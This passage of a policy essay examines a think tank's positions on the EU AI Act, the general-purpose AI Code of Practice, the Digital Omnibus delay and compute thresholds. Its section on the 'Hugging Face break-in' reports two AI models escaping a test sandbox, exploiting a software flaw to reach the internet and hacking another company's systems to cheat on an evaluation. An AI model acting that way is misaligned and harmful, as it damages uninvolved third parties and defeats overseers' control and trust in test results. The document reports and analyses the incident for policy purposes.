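The Center doesn't really answer them. Few people will read a model's documentation, but researchers and journalists can read it on everyone else's behalf. The Stanford study that the Center cited in 2023 had to leave out many of the draft Act's requirements because too little information was public. Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold some items, such as the training data itself, but a weak one for withholding the whole form.

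### Existing law and copyright

Companies in the EU already face many digital and sectoral laws, and the Center also feared that overlapping duties would discourage businesses from entering the market or growing there. It wanted the AI Office to study the existing rules first and use the Code only to fill gaps in them.

Its main example was copyright. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. The Center wanted the Code to explain how to respect these opt-outs, without adding burdens or requiring a particular technology.

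The final Code officially only gives guidance on existing duties and is not supposed to impose "additional burdens", according to the law firm Paul Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Still, the copyright chapter is more specific than the Center wanted. In the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to obeying robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should not visit. They must also respect other widely adopted opt-out signals, avoid known piracy sites, take steps to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and handle complaints from rightsholders.

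Robots.txt was controversial because its designers did not intend it for copyright. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rightsholders found it too limited but could not agree on a replacement. The drafters' solution, a named minimum plus whatever else becomes standard, seems reasonable. It gives companies some of the clarity the Center asked for, which a general reference to best practice would not have. But the Center was right about duplication in one respect, because following the chapter is not the same as complying with copyright law, and a signatory still has to check the national rules wherever it copies protected works.

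In the third draft, the drafters made the assessment of several risks to fundamental rights optional because they thought that other parts of the Act and other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt with these risks better. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws don't deal with the risks to rights that come from general-purpose models.

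CDT had a point, because two laws can deal with the same harm without duplicating each other if they apply to different companies. The Digital Services Act, for example, is aimed mainly at platforms, so it does little about bias that a developer has built into a model. In its submission, the Center asked the AI Office to look for gaps as well as overlaps, but the only example it worked through was an overlap.

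### Innovation and a minimal first version

The Center also wanted the Code to state that its core focus was to promote AI innovation and adoption. The Center reasoned that technology and policy were both changing quickly, and that a single purpose would help the AI Office decide unforeseen questions.

In the final Code, innovation is one aim among several, alongside a well-functioning internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. This matches Article 1 of the Act, and the drafters could hardly have put innovation first when the law does not. They did choose a single purpose to guide doubtful cases, but it was safety rather than innovation. The safety chapter requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and reduce systemic risks.

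The Center advised the AI Office to develop the Code as a "minimum viable product", the software term for a basic working version that developers release and then improve in rounds. The Office would start with duties that companies could already meet, judging by what they were already doing, and add to them as research advanced. The Center warned that trying to satisfy everyone who answered the consultation would produce unrealistic rules.

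The Code did become more compact. The third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of them on safety and security, according to the European Commission, and the final text has 12. The AI Office can also have it reviewed later, and technical standards will eventually supplement it. But its initial requirements are stricter than the Center proposed. The safety chapter often requires methods that are "at least state of the art", and defines the state of the art as going beyond the best practice providers already accept. The Code makes some allowances, such as simpler reports for smaller companies and a right to replace the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objective.

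Starting from current practice means nobody has to promise something impossible, but if the whole industry tests its models poorly, poor testing becomes the standard.

### "Actual" and "speculative" risk

Two of the Center's recommendations on systemic risk are in tension. One was to use the work of AI safety institutes, standards bodies and international organisations to decide which risks to cover and how to test for them. Companies would then face similar expectations in different countries, and the AI Office would need to recruit fewer scarce specialists. The concern about recruitment was reasonable, since the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

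The final Code went this way. Its drafters took international approaches into account when they chose four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

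The other recommendation was to "segregate actual risk from speculative risk". The Center accepted that research into possible future risks was essential, but it wanted companies' obligations to focus primarily on "known and observed risks". It thought this would direct effort to real threats and make the Code a practical tool instead of "a hypothetical framework". In its submission, the Center did not name any risk it considered speculative, or say how much evidence would make a risk actual.

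On this point the Code does nearly the opposite. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and agree to consider where research is heading when they identify risks. The Act left the drafters little choice, because it defines systemic risk partly by its "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, and a code limited to observed harms would have covered only part of Article 55. The Center's two recommendations also conflict over loss of control, which was on the international agenda but had hardly been seen outside research.

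There is a case for the Center's distinction, because a company can measure how often a model rates women's job applications lower but can't easily test for an event nobody has seen. A test based on guesswork may produce little except paperwork. Some critics who did not want a weaker Code were also uneasy about its priorities. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* objected that the third draft put existential risks ahead of health, safety and fundamental rights. *EU AI Act*, comments by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, expressed concern about defining risks outside an established scientific consensus.

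The Center could have joined these critics if it had applied its principle consistently. Discrimination by automated systems is a well-documented harm, so a code that put observed risks first would have ranked it above nuclear accidents. The final text partly addresses their criticism. Signatories must consider fundamental rights when they list the risks a model might pose, but only the four risks above are always on the list.

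### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation run by the company. According to Stan, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the evaluation. Stan called it the first documented case of its kind. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and described it as an "unprecedented cyber incident".

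The incident is a reason not to limit a code to observed harms. In September 2024, a code limited in this way might have covered people who use AI to hack, but probably not AI agents that attack a company nobody had told them to attack, because that risk was still speculative.

However, the Center asked for greater emphasis on observed risks, not a strict limit to them, so the Code might still have included a lighter duty on loss of control. The Center also expected the Code to develop in rounds, so the AI Office could have added the risk after July 2026. But companies would then not have had to prepare for an attack until after the first one had harmed someone.

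The break-in doesn't show that the Code works, either. OpenAI is a signatory, and the safety chapter already listed loss of control as a risk and called for sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop models from copying themselves elsewhere. The agents got out despite these commitments, though the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules because its powers began on 2 August 2026.

The rules on reporting may have been more useful. The safety chapter gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office, and considers the break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents might not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the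 Act covers models that escape during testing. This is unclear because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and a company may test a model long before releasing it.

The Center left blank the parts of the consultation that included containment and incident reporting, so it advised on which risks to cover but not on what companies should do about them.

### The Center's contacts with EU officials

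The Center advised the AI Office directly in its September 2024 submission, which is public. It does not appear to have published comments on the later drafts or the final Code, so its view of the result is unclear. At least one person who worked on the Act in Parliament, Kai Zenner, spoke at the Center's 2022 webinar.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that large AI companies had better access to the Code's drafters than civil society groups did, partly through separate workshops for model providers. The complaint does not describe the Center's own role, since it doesn't build models, but some model providers are ITIF donors. Those companies could make their case in the workshops while a think tank they help to fund made a similar one in the consultation. The submission described ITIF as "a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank" and did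 not mention its corporate funding.

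## Delay, simplification and enforcement, 2025 to 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. During 2025 several governments and many companies asked the Commission to halt this timetable. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules but kept the dates for general-purpose models.

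### The campaign for a pause

Poland, which then chaired the Council, suggested a pause when telecommunications ministers met in early June 2025. The Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Supporters of a delay pointed out that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. A standard turns a general requirement, such as human oversight, into something a company can check. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law.

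On 3 July the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) put the number at 44, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas and Mistral. The duties for general-purpose models were 30 days away and the Code of Practice had not yet come out, so developers had some reason to complain that they didn't know what the Commission would accept.

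The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no grace period, there is no pause".

On 9 July more than 40 organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer group BEUC, published EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They feared that a delay would weaken protections that lawmakers had spent years negotiating, and that even "targeted changes" could grow into a wider rollback. They also objected to using late standards as an excuse, because they mainly blamed industry for the lateness. But industry's role can only be part of the explanation, because governments had also been slow to set up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, which companies could do little about.

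Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, joined the calls for delay in September. He wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Castro had given almost the same reason in December 2023, when he said lawmakers should have "hit pause" on the whole Act. But Draghi did not object to the timetable for general-purpose models. He thought the first rules had caused no major complications and the codes of practice had clarified companies' responsibilities.

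The following week, Commission official Yvo Volman told MEPs that there would be no "overall moratorium", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. That did not rule out a partial delay, which the Commission proposed two months later.

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, answered Draghi in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*. He argued that a pause leaves a law's design faults in place, so companies face the same rigid rules later. He said the Act originally based its duties on the sector in which people used AI, but large language models did not fit within a single sector, so lawmakers had to add rules based on what models can do. He expected technology to outgrow the law again and wanted the Act to include triggers for revising it, such as a set number of reported incidents or level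 of compliance costs for small companies.

Schrepel's history is awkward for the Center because it suggests that rules on applications alone had already failed to cope with ChatGPT. But his remedy is incomplete, because a trigger determines when lawmakers should revise the law but not how. Many incidents would be a reason for stricter rules and high costs a reason for lighter ones, and the EU could easily have both at once.

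### What the Center asked for in 2025

In its 2025 statements, the Center asked for simplification rather than a pause. In April, the Commission published a plan to expand Europe's computing capacity and use of AI. Bhatti (2025), in *EU’s AI Ambitions Take a Step Forward, but Regulatory Reform Must Follow*, called the plan a "long-overdue course correction" and asked the EU to simplify the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. She did not name any provisions to change.

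Bhatti was more specific on 3 June in the Center for Data Innovation's *Written Evidence Submission on the European Union’s Apply AI Strategy* (2025), which asked for clear guidance on compliance, less documentation and broad access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under a regulator's supervision. She also wanted simplification to help large firms, including developers of foundation models, because smaller companies depend on their products. As evidence that rules were delaying AI products, she cited news reports that Google had held back an AI feature in most member states and that some Llama 4 models were not available in the EU.

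The Center seems to have made no statement on the Polish proposal, the companies' letter or the Commission's refusals in July and September. On 8 October, Castro (2025) responded to the finished Apply AI strategy in *Brussels Can't Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations*. He blamed Europe's slow adoption of AI on its "stifling regulatory climate", starting with the AI Act, rather than on a lack of talent or ambition. He wanted the EU to fix the policies that discouraged innovation but did not ask for a pause or repeal.

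Castro gave no evidence for this explanation. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, though companies may well hold back because of rules they expect. The Center itself had listed other obstacles that public bodies and companies share in its submission four months earlier, including limited technical expertise, outdated infrastructure and tight budgets. If those matter as much as the Center suggested, simplifying the Act would solve only part of the problem.

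### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* reports that 127 civil society groups had warned six days earlier of the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history.

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules to the standards. Once it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, companies would have six more months to comply for the listed uses and 12 for products. Even if the standards were not ready, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 for products. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission expected all its changes to the Act to save up to €429.5 million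 a year in administrative costs. Just over half of that would come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, which is hard to reconcile with such large savings.

Bhatti (2025), in *Until Europe Admits Its Regulatory Mistakes*, welcomed the delay but thought it would "kick the can down the road". She objected that the Commission was treating flawed rules as if they were merely hard to implement, and that the heaviest burdens still fell on large companies. Like Schrepel, she thought a delay would not fix the law, but he wanted rules that could adapt in either direction, while she wanted the Commission to remove "roadblocks to innovation". She didn't say in the statement which parts of the AI Act were roadblocks, so it is unclear whether she wanted a shorter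 high-risk list, an end to the duties on models or something closer to repeal.

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, a guide from an independent information site, puts the delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, which matches the latest dates in the Commission's proposal.

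| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
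| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The companies had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of duties. They got 16 months at most, and no delay for general-purpose models. Civil society groups failed to prevent the delay, which leaves people with less protection. Job applicants rejected by hiring software can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but the software's maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight until December 2027.

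The groups did better on registration and staff training. The Commission had wanted to let providers skip registration if they decided a system on the list was not in fact high-risk. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the registration duty but reduces the information required. It also keeps a weaker duty on staff training. Companies must support their employees' understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The savings may therefore be smaller than the Commission estimated.

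The Omnibus narrows the definition of a "safety component", which largely settles the Center's December 2022 complaint that smartphones could count as high-risk products. AI does not count as a safety component if its provider intends it solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance, and being part of a regulated product is not enough to make it one. The Center does not appear to have commented on the adopted law.

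The Center got less of what it wanted for large companies. The Omnibus extends the Act's concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, and gives both groups priority access to a new EU-level sandbox. The big developers that Bhatti wanted to include mainly get extra time. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, also judged the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time.

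### Enforcement for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require changes. The Commission can impose fines.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model will therefore generally deal with one EU regulator instead of authorities in each member state. This helps with the "fragmented compliance obligations" that the Center complained about in June 2025, and it mostly benefits large developers. It also adds work for an office whose model evaluation unit was already small. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to provide enough staff and money but doesn't set a figure.

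### Maldonado on compute thresholds

On 28 August 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado returned to the question of which models should face extra rules, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California, New York and Illinois now define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for any of these thresholds.

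She first argues that fixed thresholds cover too many models. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration first used that figure in 2023. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will no longer be exceptional, but their developers would still have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports.

Thresholds based on training compute can also miss capable models. Better training methods achieve the same performance with less computing power. Developers can derive a small model from a large one, for example by distillation, which means training the small model to imitate the large one's output. Reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which these thresholds do not count.

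Maldonado agrees with Castro, who called the EU threshold "arbitrary" in 2024, but she treats the Act more fairly. She explains that developers can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and credits the EU with defining "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models instead of by a fixed number. She also notes that the Commission can change the threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware. California's law requires only an annual reassessment. Schrepel is less impressed with the Commission's power because he considers the procedure slow and often politicised.

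Maldonado also departs from the Center's earlier view that law should leave the underlying models alone. She accepts that a small number of models have capabilities that "warrant exceptional regulation", and her argument is about how to identify them. She would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to separate laws on how people use AI. This resembles the AI Act's two-part structure, which Prabhakar rejected in 2023 when he wanted rules for applications only. However, Maldonado addresses her recommendation to the US Congress, so her post may not mean that the Center now accepts the EU's duties for models.

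Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This differs somewhat from the EU approach she praises, which compares models with the current frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after better models come out. Under the EU approach it could eventually escape the extra duties, but under a definition based on the danger itself it would not. Her proposal seems better for safety, but it could also cover more models every year, which she wants to avoid.

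### Nagrath on the cost to American firms

Writing for ITIF on 22 September, Nagrath (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act burdens American companies most and could help China catch up. The Center does not appear to have made the same argument. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington.

Her evidence on market share is strong for general-purpose AI. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the EU threshold, seven are American and only one is European. Her evidence is thinner for high-risk systems. She relies on Palantir's police contracts and an industry report that lists 20 leading companies in health care AI, 65 percent of them American, but neither shows who supplies most high-risk systems in Europe.

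American firms will probably pay the largest share of the total cost, but largely because they sell the most. A Chinese or European company that offers the same kind of model in the EU has the same duties. Large developers can spread the cost more easily, as The Future Society's 2023 estimate suggested.

Nagrath describes the compliance costs as significant but gives no figure for them. Her claim is hard to check because the available figures are forecasts. The Commission originally put the maximum cost for a company at €10,000, according to Niestadt, and acknowledged in 2025 that several of its estimates might be too low. Nobody can yet measure the cost of complying with the rules for high-risk systems, because those rules won't apply until December 2027.

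She is more precise about fines. They can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and she uses Microsoft to show how this could exceed what a company earns from AI. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and projected about $13 billion a year from AI. The highest possible fine would be:

7% × $281.7 billion ≈ $19.7 billion

That ceiling applies only to banned practices such as social scoring. For breaches of the duties on general-purpose models or high-risk systems, which are the subject of most of her article, the ceiling is 3 percent:

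3% × $281.7 billion ≈ $8.5 billion

This is still an enormous sum, and could exceed the revenue of a single product, but it is less than Microsoft's projected AI revenue. It is also a maximum, and the actual fine could be much lower. Lawmakers also have a reason to use total turnover, since a fine based only on AI revenue would hardly deter a company that gives its AI away to support another business.

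### Grady on open models

In another piece for the Center, *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*, published on 30 September, Grady argues that Europe is unlikely to build the world's best closed model and should try to lead in open ones. He cites an estimate that a leading closed model would cost Europe more than €800 billion over three years. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 percent for the United States, and American investors put about ten times as much venture capital into AI in 2025 as EU investors did.

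Grady thinks open models need less concentration of money and computing power because many organisations can improve and adapt them. He estimates that they lag closed models by about four months. China currently benefits most from this approach, but he thinks Europe could offer an alternative that people trust more. Europe already has Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, as well as strong universities and specialised industrial firms. He calls on the EU to support open models by acting on licensing, intellectual property, liability and data.

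Grady blames regulation only "in part" for Europe's weak position. This view is more cautious than Castro's October 2025 statement and fits the figures better. Europe would still be short of computing power and capital if the EU repealed the AI Act.

He also argues that open models help safety because more researchers can inspect and test them. That is true, but people can also easily remove the models' safeguards, as Hacker warned in 2023.

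The Act's exemption for open-source models helps Grady's strategy somewhat, but a European model good enough to compete with the leading Chinese ones would probably need more than 10^25 operations of training, and so would normally lose the exemption. Its developer could argue that a model four months behind the frontier does not match the most advanced ones. The developer would still have to comply with the full set of duties while the Commission considered the argument, and the most advanced models would have improved again four months later.
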